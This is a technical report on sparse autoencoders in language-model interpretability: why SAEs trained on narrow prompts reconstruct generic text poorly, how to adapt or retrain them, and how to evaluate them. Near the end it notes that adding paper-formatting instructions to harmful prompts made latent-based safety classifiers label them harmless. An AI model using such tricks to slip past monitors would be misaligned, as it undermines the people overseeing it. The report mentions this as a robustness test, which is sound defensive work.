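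Some of their other results suggest that typos do disturb the language model. With typos in only 5% of words, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. On a version designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised, accuracy fell less, from 53.7% to 46.3% with typos in 75% of words, and the number of active latents rose by up to about 10%.

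The energy score also helped predict which misspelt passages would be most useful for fine-tuning the toy model. Fine-tuning on passages from the top 30% of scores gave a final loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on passages from the bottom 10%. The score therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, what the model hadn't learned. Missing latents could still contribute to the score, since text that is new to the model can also be new to the SAE.

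When a task SAE has a high error on generic text, an unusual state in the model is a much less likely cause, because the model was pretrained on similar text and should produce ordinary activations on web pages. A user can check this by measuring the model's next-token loss without the SAE. If the loss is normal for that kind of text, the SAE is the more likely cause.

A more direct comparison is to run a broadly trained SAE with the same width and design, and a similar L0, on the same activations. If the broad SAE reconstructs them about as well as it usually does, the problem lies in the narrow SAE. By this standard, the chat SAE's shortfall on web text came from the SAE itself, because the web SAE explained more of the variance in the same activations.

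If both SAEs do unusually badly, the model may be in an unusual state, or the broad SAE's training corpus may have lacked that kind of text. Another test is to train a new SAE on part of the unfamiliar text and evaluate it on the rest. If the error returns to normal at the same L0, that suggests the earlier SAEs were missing latents. If it stays high despite plenty of training text, the activations are probably hard to break into a few features.

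Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a frozen-decoder test on synthetic data. When the narrow SAE causes the failure, this test can show whether retraining the encoder may be enough or the dictionary needs new directions.

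## Continuing to train an existing autoencoder

When an SAE lacks latents for some kind of text, researchers can keep training it instead of starting again. Most studies of this adapt a broadly trained SAE to a narrower domain, which is the reverse of making a narrow SAE work on generic text. In a comparison that comes close to a direct test of narrow training, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a broad SAE on a single domain and measured how well it still worked on general text (*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*).

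### Four ways to adapt a trained SAE

In full fine-tuning, training simply continues on text from the new domain. Every weight can change, including those of latents that already worked well.

A more cautious method freezes the existing latents, adds new ones and trains only those. The new latents can start from random weights or from copies of the latents that are most active on the new domain.

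Stitching copies latents from one SAE into another. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) to compare SAEs of different widths. Koriagin and colleagues used a variant to adapt an existing SAE. They fully fine-tuned a copy of the SAE, found the latents whose directions had changed most, and copied those into the original.

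Copied latents can make reconstruction worse. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and both the original latent and a near-copy fire with strength 1. The reconstruction then contains the feature at strength 2, so the squared error is 1, the same as if neither had fired. When Leask and colleagues moved latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768, the latents that worsened reconstruction were mostly those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to an existing latent. Less similar latents tended to improve reconstruction. They therefore removed the old latents that closely resembled the ones they inserted.

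The last method freezes the original SAE and trains a residual SAE on its errors. If the original turns an activation $x$ into $\hat{x}$, the error is $e = x - \hat{x}$. The residual SAE reads the whole activation but tries to predict only the error:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

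Here $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the sparsity penalty. The combined reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. For example, if the activation is (4, 2, 1) and the original SAE returns (4, 1, 0), the residual SAE should return (0, 1, 1). Koriagin and colleagues gave the residual SAE no decoder bias, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction when none of its latents fire.

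The combined error is $x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e}) = e - \hat{e}$, so minimising the residual SAE's squared error also minimises the pair's squared error. Adding new latents to a frozen SAE gives the same squared error if the old latents' strengths stay the same. The main difference is that a residual SAE has its own limit on the number of active latents, while latents added to the original may have to share the old latents' limit.

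### One domain's gain and the loss on general text

Koriagin and colleagues compared these methods on layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open base model. They trained the original SAE on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and adapted it to speeches from United Nations debates. Each method used 1 billion tokens of these speeches. Every method except full fine-tuning added or copied 1,024 latents.

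| Method | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9% | 50 | 69.3% | 56 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |
| New latents, random start | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| New latents, started from the most active | 71.4% | 52 | 77.0% | 64 |
| Stitching | 71.9% | 50 | 70.3% | 57 |
| Residual SAE | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |

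Full fine-tuning gave by far the best result on UN debates, cutting unexplained variance from 30.7% to 15.0%. On general text, unexplained variance rose from 28.1% to 48.5%, even though the SAE activated 81 latents per token instead of 50. Many of those latents were probably the wrong ones. Koriagin and colleagues call the worse performance on general text catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a network losing what it learned earlier as it trains on new data.

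They found the same pattern with chemistry texts and Russian web pages.

| SAE fine-tuned on | Explained variance on that domain, before and after | Explained variance on general text afterwards | L0 on general text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 69.3% to 85.0% | 51.5% | 81 |
| Chemistry | 57.1% to 83.7% | 44.8% | 95 |
| Russian web pages | 45.5% to 82.9% | 51.7% | 66 |

The chemistry SAE worsened the most on general text, and its training text was also unusually predictable. With the original SAE's reconstructions, Qwen's loss was only 0.94 on chemistry, compared with 2.39 on general text. Russian web pages are in a different language from most of the general text but cover many subjects, and training on them did no more damage than training on UN debates. These results suggest that a lack of variety may hurt an SAE more than an unfamiliar subject or language does, but three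 domains are too few to establish this.

These rows are closely relevant to narrow training because the SAE was trained on one domain for its last billion tokens and then tested on reconstructing generic text. General text was already familiar to the language model, and only the SAE's weights changed. The drop of 20 to 27 percentage points is much larger than the 6.7 points by which the chat SAE trailed the web SAE on web text, although that comparison used a smaller model and a more varied training corpus.

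An SAE trained from scratch on a small prompt set should probably do worse on generic text than a fine-tuned one, partly because it never learned general latents. During fine-tuning on UN debates, a latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it may stay nearly unchanged and still be useful on other text. In an SAE trained from scratch on the debates, an unused latent would stay close to its random starting weights.

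A prompt set also contains much less text. The 20,000 prompts that Makelov and colleagues used would contain about 280,000 tokens at 14 tokens each, compared with a billion here. UN speeches also vary in subject, length and wording, whereas many words in a prompt template never change. A task SAE usually has fewer latents too. So 51.5% is probably optimistic for a task SAE, but this is an inference, because Koriagin and colleagues didn't train an SAE from scratch on any of the three domains.

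Part of the damage may be easy to repair. Koriagin and colleagues trained with a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, then replaced it with fixed thresholds set on each SAE's own training text. This explains why the fine-tuned SAE has an L0 of exactly 50 on UN debates and a much higher one elsewhere. Thresholds set on general text would bring L0 back down and might remove some of the wrong latents, but they couldn't restore directions that fine-tuning had changed.

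### Adding latents without losing the old ones

The residual SAE had almost no effect on general text because it rarely fired there. Koriagin and colleagues trained it to use five latents per token, and it added about five to L0 on UN debates but zero, after rounding, on general text. When they allowed it 50 latents per token, it added 22 to L0 on general text but changed explained variance there by only 0.2 percentage points, so the extra latents did little harm or good outside the domain.

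Adding new latents directly worked nearly as well. On UN debates, the randomly initialized version needed three more active latents to match the residual SAE's explained variance. On chemistry and Russian, the added latents explained 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points more of the variance than the residual SAE, but again with more active latents. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the residual SAE strikes the best balance, but its advantage over adding latents is small, which is expected because the two methods have nearly the same objective.

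Stitching raised explained variance on UN debates by only one percentage point, possibly because the copied latents had started out as latents for general text. When Koriagin and colleagues stitched in latents for all three domains at once, explained variance on UN debates fell to 67.0%, from 69.5% without adaptation in the same test. Three residual SAEs used together reached 77.0% on the debates and 71.5% on general text.

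Small differences between these methods may be noise. The paper gives three scores for the same combination of three residual SAEs on general text, ranging from 71.2% to 71.5%. For stitching, the range is 67.4% to 68.5%. Full fine-tuning lost 20 points or more, so variation this small doesn't affect the finding that it caused forgetting.

A few new latents can recover much of the variance that an SAE misses in other languages. The original SAE, trained mostly on English, explained only 34.8% of the variance on Japanese text. Adding a residual SAE with 1,024 latents raised this to 69.5%, while L0 rose only from 58 to 63. Six other languages started between 45.5% and 56.8% and ended between 72.5% and 74.8%. Since 1,024 latents can't represent a whole vocabulary, most of the gain probably came from common features such as grammar or the language itself. An SAE trained on a narrow prompt set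 might improve just as quickly on generic text at first, then much more slowly once only rare concepts were missing.

Koriagin and colleagues also tested whether the new latents were interpretable. They had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. In one version, the new latents averaged 0.75 on chemistry text, and a sample of the original latents averaged 0.67 on general text. Chemistry text may be easier to describe, so the difference doesn't establish that the new latents are clearer. The scores do suggest that the new latents represent real properties of the domain rather than arbitrary corrections to the original SAE.

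### Mixed data and too little data

Fine-tuning can also mix general text with domain text. Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of training steps and the mixture of data, and plotted explained variance on general text against explained variance on UN debates. The residual SAE came closer to the best combination of the two than these simpler forms of fine-tuning did, and it needed no general text. They present this result only as a plot, so they give no exact figures for how much forgetting a given amount of general text prevents.

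The residual SAE needs a large amount of domain text. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Beyond 200 million, the reduction was under 1%. The paper is inconsistent about how much text is needed to avoid the larger reductions, since a figure caption puts the threshold at 50 million tokens. A prompt set of 280,000 tokens is far too small by any of these figures.

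Undertrained latents are harmful because the combined reconstruction includes whatever they add. A latent that hasn't yet learned to respond only to diplomatic language may fire on an ordinary web page and add its direction to the reconstruction. Testing only on UN debates could miss this, because the same latent might already be improving reconstruction there. Koriagin and colleagues therefore recommend tracking performance on general text throughout training.

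### Changing the decoder alone

All of these methods need gradient-based training, usually on millions of tokens. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called GAE that needs much less computation. GAE leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same latents fire with the same strengths, and recalculates only the decoder from about 2,000 activations. This took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, not counting the search for good settings.

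The method starts from the directions in which activations are largest. For activations $h$ from the new text, it computes the matrix $M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ and takes the $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. The decoder has a corresponding subspace, spanned by its $r$ strongest directions. The distance between the two is

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F,$$

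where each $\Pi$ projects an activation onto one of the subspaces.

In two dimensions with $r = 1$, each subspace is a line. Suppose $M$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1. Projecting activations onto the best line loses an average squared length of 1. If the decoder's line is 30 degrees from the best line, the additional loss is $(9-1)\sin^2 30° = 2$, so the total loss is 3. Lim and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this additional loss in higher dimensions, both proportional to $\Delta^2$.

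GAE first rotates the decoder directions into the active subspace, using the rotation that changes them least. It can then refit the decoder by regression to reconstruct the new activations from the existing latent strengths. A penalty keeps the refitted directions close to the rotated ones.

Lim and colleagues started with TopK SAEs trained on broad text and tested them on recent web pages, companies' financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. The filings and HaluEval are narrower than the training text, so those tests reverse this report's question. The web pages are generic text from after the models' pretraining. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used a public Llama Scope SAE and tested it only on HaluEval. The table gives the size of the change in the model's loss, so lower is better.

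| Model and text | Original SAE | Fine-tuned SAE | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web pages | 0.0185 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.0089 | 0.0068 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2, HaluEval | 0.0406 | 0.0218 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, web pages | 0.0216 | 0.0216 | 0.0207 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.0170 | 0.0131 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia-1.4B, HaluEval | 0.0252 | 0.0174 | 0.0163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval | 0.0652 | 0.0609 | 0.0602 |

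GAE had the lowest value in every row, but its advantage over fine-tuning was small on the largest model. Lim and colleagues also removed the 32 most important latents and measured how far the target token's score fell, relative to the drop from removing all latents. On financial filings with GPT-2, this measure rose from 0.667 with the original SAE to 0.809 with GAE. These tests used only the last token of each prompt, and they chose GAE's settings separately for each kind of text.

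As baselines, Lim and colleagues retrained SAEs from scratch and trained residual SAEs, each on 100 million tokens of the new text. The retrained SAEs changed Pythia's loss more than the original SAE did on both web pages and filings. The residual SAEs did slightly worse than no adaptation for GPT-2 on filings and HaluEval. Koriagin and colleagues used ten times as many tokens, which may be why their residual SAEs worked better.

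Misaligned subspaces are a weaker explanation for SAEs than for transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a component's output from its input. For the GPT-2 transcoder, the distance between subspaces rose from 5.9 on the original text to 9.8 on financial filings, out of a maximum of about 11.3 for $r = 64$. For the GPT-2 SAE, it was already 9.8 on the original text and rose only to 11.0. GAE also improved the latent-removal measure on held-out text from the SAEs' own training corpora, so part of its benefit doesn't come from correcting for a change of text.

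GAE could help a narrow SAE only where the right latents already fire. A new decoder can move the SAE's output towards directions that matter on generic text, but if the encoder gives two different activations the same latent strengths, any decoder will reconstruct them identically. Lim and colleagues don't test the adapted decoder on the original text, so anyone who uses it should keep the old decoder as well.

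### Fine-tuning on chat data

In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues adapted Gemma Scope SAEs to chat. The SAEs released for the chat model had been trained on its activations from pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not from its own replies. The researchers suspected that the SAEs lacked latents for chat-specific features. They either fine-tuned existing SAEs on real chat data or trained new ones on chat data alone.

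Both approaches improved the detection of harmful requests, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. They tested the classifiers on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) that differed from the training examples. A classifier using the raw activations scored an AUC above 0.999 on these prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs closed only about half the gap between classifiers using their latents and those using the raw activations.

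Fine-tuning on more suitable text helped, but the SAE's reconstructions still lacked some information needed for the task. A classifier trained on the Gemma Scope reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the difference to 0.039.

The researchers also reset a random share of the existing latents before fine-tuning, to make room for new ones in case all of them were already in use. This made no clear difference in detecting harmful requests and could make the latents harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning was too short for the replacements to become as well trained as the latents they replaced. They warn that their experiments were noisy, so they could have missed small benefits.

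Smith and colleagues recommend training an SAE on pretraining data and then fine-tuning it on a little chat data. Google DeepMind later used the same order at scale. According to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a pretrained Gemma 3 model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. Smith and colleagues compared their SAEs on chat data, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning worsened performance on ordinary web pages.

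Released SAEs can also need preparation before fine-tuning. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that Gemma Scope training divided activations by a constant so that their average squared length was 1. The published weights include this scaling, but the constant isn't available. If someone fine-tunes on raw activations with a typical length of 100, the squared errors are 10,000 times larger than in the original training. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't grow with the errors, so it would have almost no effect. The remedy is to undo the scaling before fine-tuning and restore it afterwards.

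### Widening a narrow SAE

None of these experiments takes an SAE trained on narrow text and continues training it on broader text. The requirements below are inferred from their results and from the earlier analysis of narrow training text.

Widening needs generic text and probably some of the original prompts. Fine-tuning on UN debates damaged the SAE on general text, and fine-tuning a task SAE on web pages alone could damage its task latents in the same way. If new latents need about 100 million tokens before they stop interfering with old ones, widening would take over 350 times as much text as the 280,000 tokens in the prompt set, and most of the saving from narrow training would be lost.

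A small SAE also needs many more latents. Widening one from 1,024 latents to 32,768 would make 97% of the dictionary new, which is close to training a broad SAE from scratch with a few latents fixed in advance. Resetting latents that seem unused would free too few of them, and some might represent names or objects that are merely rare in the prompts.

Freezing the old latents is riskier here than in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, because the frozen SAE would make errors on much of the new text. For example, a latent that merges features $u$ and $v$ leaves an error of $(u-v)/2$ when only $u$ is present. A residual SAE would learn to add this difference, which corrects the error but isn't a feature of the language model. Researchers would do better to let such latents change. They could discourage unnecessary changes by penalizing the distance between old and new decoder directions,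 as GAE does.

The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ needs refitting because it contains whatever the training prompts had in common. A residual SAE without a decoder bias suits an original SAE trained on broad data, but it couldn't correct this offset directly. Changing $b_{\text{pre}}$ by $\delta$ also changes the input to every latent, but adding $W_{\text{enc}}\delta$ to the encoder bias cancels that change exactly. The old latents then fire as before, and the decoder gets a better constant.

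Researchers should set the thresholds on a mixture of generic text and the original prompts, then check L0 and reconstruction error on each separately, because a threshold that works well on one may work poorly on the other.

The meanings of the old latents then need to be checked. Even if a latent's decoder direction has barely moved, changes to the encoder or threshold can make it fire on different text. Lim and colleagues' method could serve as part of this check. They chose latents for nationalities, first names and professions in a GPT-2 transcoder before adapting it, and then measured each latent's direct contribution to the model's output. After GAE, the contribution kept its sign in 93–96% of cases. Checking a narrow SAE would also require labelled examples from generic text, because a latent can keep its effect on the output even if its label fits only the original prompts.

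A small trial could show whether continuing to train a narrow SAE on generic text is worthwhile. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares a frozen SAE with a fine-tuned copy to study language models trained on their own output. If fine-tuning closes the performance gap, the dictionary was out of date, and if the gap remains, the model's representation has changed. Fine-tuning a narrow SAE doesn't change the model, so a remaining gap would point to too few latents, too little training or a poor starting point. Training a new SAE of the same width on the same text would show whether the old weights helped.

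Researchers who already have a broad SAE for the same model and layer can avoid these problems by freezing it and adding a residual SAE for their task. Koriagin and colleagues found that this approach preserved performance on general text, but they trained their residual SAEs on a billion tokens. One trained on 20,000 short prompts might damage the broad SAE's reconstructions of generic text, so it would be safer to use the residual SAE only on those prompts.

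## Training on broader data from the start

Widening a task SAE needs so much generic text and so many new latents that training a new SAE on broad data may take little more compute. A new SAE also doesn't start with merged latents or an offset fitted to one template. Training one involves choosing how varied the text should be, how much of it to use, and whether to add extra text from the task.

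### Breadth and the number of tokens

Generating more tokens from the same prompt template gives better estimates of the features the prompts already contain, but no information about other features. A program could fill new names into the template until it had produced a billion tokens, and the prompts would still share one language, format and subject, and end after about 14 tokens.

A corpus can be broad in one way and narrow in another. The web pages that Koriagin and colleagues used covered many subjects but were mostly in English, and the resulting SAE did badly on Japanese. Passage length also matters, because with a fixed number of tokens, longer passages leave room for fewer documents. A million tokens could come from 1,000 passages of 1,000 tokens, which cover late positions, or from 10,000 passages of 100 tokens, which cover ten times as many documents.

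Some chat models are trained on text with the tags "Human:" and "Assistant:" before each turn. If the language model was trained with these tags, Bricken and colleagues recommend including them in both the SAE's training text and the classifier's examples. Otherwise, they recommend leaving them out of both. Adding the tags to the classifier's examples improved classifiers built on latents.

An SAE can sometimes handle a format that its training text lacked. Templeton and colleagues trained on no text with dialogue tags, yet several latents fired on a wide variety of tagged prompts. One of these latents apparently represented concepts of dialogue and assistants learned from ordinary text. A training corpus may therefore not need every format, as long as it contains something similar.

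### Published training sets

In 2024, *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* gave researchers general-purpose SAEs for two families of open models. The newer *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained its SAEs on text from the same distribution as the models' pretraining text, then fine-tuned the SAEs for the chat versions on real user prompts and the Gemma models' replies.

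Research papers often use much less text. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) trained most of its SAEs on 50 million tokens of the Pile to test a new constraint on the encoder. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used 100 to 150 million tokens per SAE. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, which compared chat and web text on Qwen, used 400 million tokens for each corpus.

| Source | Training text | Tokens | Width | Model |
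|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues | Prompts for one task | About 280,000 (estimate) | 1,024 | GPT-2 Small |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | Clinical questions and answers | About 50 million | 16,000 to 1 million | Gemma 2 |
| Brzozowski and Chung | The Pile | 50 million | 4,000 to 65,000 | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B |
| Cho and colleagues | The Pile, FineWeb or text generated by the model | 100–150 million | 12,288 to 18,432 | GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B |
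| *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* | Chat or the Pile | 400 million | 32,768 | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat |
| *Gemma Scope* | Broad text | 4–16 billion | 16,384 to 1 million | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B |
| McDougall and colleagues | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data | Not given | 16,000 to 1 million | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B |
| Gao and colleagues | Broad text | 40 billion | 16 million | GPT-4 |

The table shows no standard ratio of tokens to latents. Gao and colleagues used about 2,500 tokens per latent, while Brzozowski and Chung used fewer than 800 for their widest SAEs. *Gemma Scope* used 4 billion tokens for its narrowest SAEs, about 244,000 per latent, and 16 billion for its widest, about 15,000 per latent. Templeton and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, the best number of latents rises somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, so it is reasonable for the ratio to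 fall as SAEs get wider.

None of the work described here establishes a minimum number of tokens or topics for training an SAE that works on generic text. There may be no single minimum, because the data needed depends on which concepts the SAE has to represent. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 50 times in 50 million tokens and 400 times in 400 million. Common grammatical features appear thousands of times in either.

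To find out how much breadth matters, researchers would have to vary the number of topics while keeping the number of tokens fixed, then do the reverse. *C²R* (2026) includes a limited version of this. It doubled the training text from 500 million to 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, and separately switched to the Pile. Its training method, which aims to make latents less redundant, stayed at or near the top on measures of redundancy. This suggests that a method that does best on one broad corpus will also do well on another, but it isn't evidence about narrow text.

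### Adding extra text on one subject

An SAE trained on broad data may still lack latents for a specialist subject. Researchers at Anthropic found few latents specific to biological weapons, even in their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 34 million latents. The most relevant ones responded more broadly to resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and drugs.

The researchers therefore added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2024). Afterwards, the most important latent for recognising harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to text about the dispersal of viral particles. They describe this result as preliminary. It shows that oversampling can produce more specific latents, but the drawbacks are unclear because they don't report the share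 of synthetic text in the mix, the number of new latents or the effect on other subjects.

Bricken and colleagues found that oversampling biology text improved the classifiers built on latents on every test set except the one labelled "human". The improvement was limited to synthetic test sets, perhaps partly because the added text was synthetic too. They also trained a dictionary on a mix with 90% biology text and applied it to prompts translated into other languages or encoded in other ways. The classifier built on its latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one built on raw activations. That comparison doesn't show whether a 90% mix is better than a 10% mix, and all the prompts were about the same subject.

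How often each concept occurs in the mix gives an estimate of the effect on other subjects. The drug name from the earlier example is 10,000 times as common in medical text as in web text, whereas a legal term might occur once in a million tokens of web text and never in medical text.

| Share of medical text | Drug name occurs once in | Legal term occurs once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
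| 10% | 100,000 tokens | 1.1 million tokens |
| 50% | 20,000 tokens | 2 million tokens |
| 90% | 11,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |

Making specialist text 10% of the training data makes the drug name 1,000 times more common and barely affects how often the legal term appears. Raising that share from 10% to 90% makes the drug name only nine times more common and the legal term nine times rarer. If the link between frequency and width holds for mixtures, a small share of specialist text gives most of the benefit with little downside.

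Prompts from a template need a much smaller share, because they also repeat fixed combinations of features. Suppose a feature occurs once in every 14-token prompt, always together with a second feature, and once in 10,000 tokens of web text, usually without it. If prompts make up 10% of the mix, almost 99% of the first feature's occurrences come from the template, so separating the two features does little to reduce the training loss. Web text supplies half of the occurrences only when the prompts' share falls to about 0.14%, or about 280,000 tokens of prompts to 200 million tokens of web text.

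Someone who wants better latents for a task should add varied text about the same things rather than thousands of copies of the template. For the prompts about Mary and John, this could include stories, emails and news reports in which named people give each other things.

### Text that the model generates itself

Cho and colleagues suspect that web text can be a poor training set for SAEs because some of it is beyond what the language model learned. They had each language model generate the text for training its SAEs, starting from only the start-of-document marker. This gives a broad corpus without outside data, and they expected SAEs trained on it to be more consistent between random seeds.

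They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each corpus. To count shared latents, they followed Paulo and Belrose's method but compared only the decoder directions. On Pythia-2.8B, the SAEs trained on generated text shared 29% of their latents, while those trained on three sets of instructions and answers shared 22%, 22% and 13%. On Pythia-1.4B, the SAEs trained on generated text and on two of the instruction sets each shared about 71%, and those trained on the other instruction set shared 61%.

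Instruction sets are narrower in format than web text, so these results are weak evidence that narrow training makes latents less reproducible. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how unfamiliar the text was to the models, but the experiment can't separate unfamiliarity from a lack of variety. Each corpus also had only one pair of seeds.

Against broad corpora, the prediction mostly failed.

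| Model | Shared latents, the Pile | Shared latents, generated text | Shared latents, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 54.1% | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9% | 38.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 18.4% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |

Generated text scored lowest on every model except GPT-2 Small, where it narrowly beat FineWeb. The GPT-2 Small result contradicts the paper's text, which reports that generated text scored lower than both web corpora on all models. Many of the gaps are small enough that another pair of seeds might reverse them.

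The generated text may have barely covered some subjects, because the first token influences what a document is about and few different tokens appeared first. Over 93% of each model's vocabulary appeared somewhere in the text, but for Gemma 2B, only 0.4% ever appeared in first position. Cho and colleagues suggest choosing first tokens more evenly or sampling more randomly.

SAEs trained on generated text did better on reconstruction, which the researchers tested on five corpora: the Pile, FineWeb, OpenWebText, TinyStories and the generated text. SAEs trained on FineWeb increased the model's loss considerably more than those trained on generated text, and their performance varied more from corpus to corpus. SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on generated text. FineWeb consists of web pages, while the Pile also contains academic papers, books and dialogue. Variety of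 format may therefore have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

SAEs trained on generated text also did best in 12 of 18 classification tests. Cho and colleagues call latents that fire on more than 10% of random tokens "fake features", and the SAEs trained on generated text had a smaller share of these in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were pretrained on the Pile. This measure detects only latents that fire very often, and the researchers didn't check whether individual latents were interpretable. Generated text therefore looks like a usable substitute when no suitable corpus exists, but not a clear improvement on the Pile.

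### What to do with a task SAE

Someone who has a task SAE and wants to study generic text should first look for a public SAE trained on the same model and layer. If one exists, they don't need to train another, and they can still use the task SAE on the task's prompts.

If no general SAE is already available for the model, training one is the safest choice. The computation needed grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so an SAE with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens needs about 46,000 times as much as one with 1,024 latents and a single pass over 280,000 tokens. This is still feasible for small models. Cho and colleagues trained their SAEs, including those for an 8-billion-parameter model, on an RTX 3090 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

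Storage can be a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per number, 400 million activations take up about 0.6 terabytes for GPT-2 Small and 3.3 terabytes for Llama-3.1-8B. Computing activations during training avoids storing them, but the language model then has to process the text again for each new SAE. Full suites take far more compute. Producing the original Gemma Scope suite of over 2,000 SAEs took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

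Training on a mixture of task text and generic text makes sense when one dictionary has to cover both, for example to check whether latents important for the task also fire elsewhere. It takes about as much compute as training a general SAE of the same size. The main risk is including too much task text, so a reasonable starting mixture has less than 1% template text and a few per cent varied text on the same subject.

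When a good general SAE already exists, fine-tuning it can replace training on a data mixture. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B on 5 million chat activations. It became competitive in sparsity and reconstruction with a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. However, they were adapting a broad SAE to chat rather than widening a task SAE.

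### An evaluation plan for generic text

A useful test would compare four SAEs on the same model and layer:

- the existing task SAE
- a general SAE with the same width
- a wider general SAE
- an SAE as wide as the third, trained on the mixture with the same number of tokens

The second SAE separates the effect of narrow data from the effect of width. Comparing the two wider SAEs shows the benefits and drawbacks of including the task text.

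The test text should come from sources that none of the SAEs trained on. Brzozowski and Chung trained on the Pile and tested on OpenWebText, which is better than testing on unused passages from the same corpus. McDougall and colleagues ran their standard tests on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens from the training distribution. The same amount of text from new sources would be enough to compare averages, but the results should be reported separately for each subject, language, format and range of token positions. Activations with unusually high norms, such as those at the start of a document, also need separate treatment, because Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs moved between base and chat models were generally bad at reconstructing them. These make up fewer than 1% of activations.

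The SAEs should be compared on the generic text at several L0 levels, with L0 matched at each. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows why one level isn't enough. Its proof uses two orthogonal features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. When both features are equally active, a merged latent like the one derived earlier reconstructs them exactly, while a latent that matches only one misses the other. Training therefore mixes the features if they sometimes occur together, even though the SAE has enough latents to represent them separately. An L0 that suits short prompts may be too low for web pages, which could contain more active features per token. McDougall and colleagues released many of their SAEs with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150, which is a sensible range to use.

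Researchers need to train each SAE with at least three seeds. For every pair of dictionaries, they can find each latent's nearest match in the other dictionary and average the cosine similarities, as Brzozowski and Chung did. They can then compare the similarity between SAEs trained on different corpora with the similarity between seeds on one corpus. They should run the calculation in both directions, because the overlap may be asymmetric. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some of its SAEs, so its users can estimate the variation between seeds without training SAEs themselves.

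Averages can't show whether a particular latent keeps its meaning. The researchers should label perhaps 20 important latents using only the task prompts. Then, without changing the labels, they should read passages from generic text where those latents fire, both strongly and weakly. If a label is right about 80% of the time, 60 passages from different documents are enough to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points. Finding 60 passages for a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens takes about 6 million tokens of text. To find cases where a latent should fire but doesn't, the researchers have to choose passages another way, such as by keyword search.

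Latents that work as a group also need testing on new kinds of examples. Smith and colleagues found that classifiers using about 20 latents worked on new examples of familiar jailbreaks but did noticeably worse on new jailbreaks. Bricken and colleagues ran a more targeted check after noticing that one latent used to predict harmless prompts fired on instructions for formatting academic papers. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, their classifiers classified almost all of the prompts as harmless. An equivalent test for a task SAE would use passages that share the template's wording but lack the labelled property, and passages that have the property but use completely different wording.

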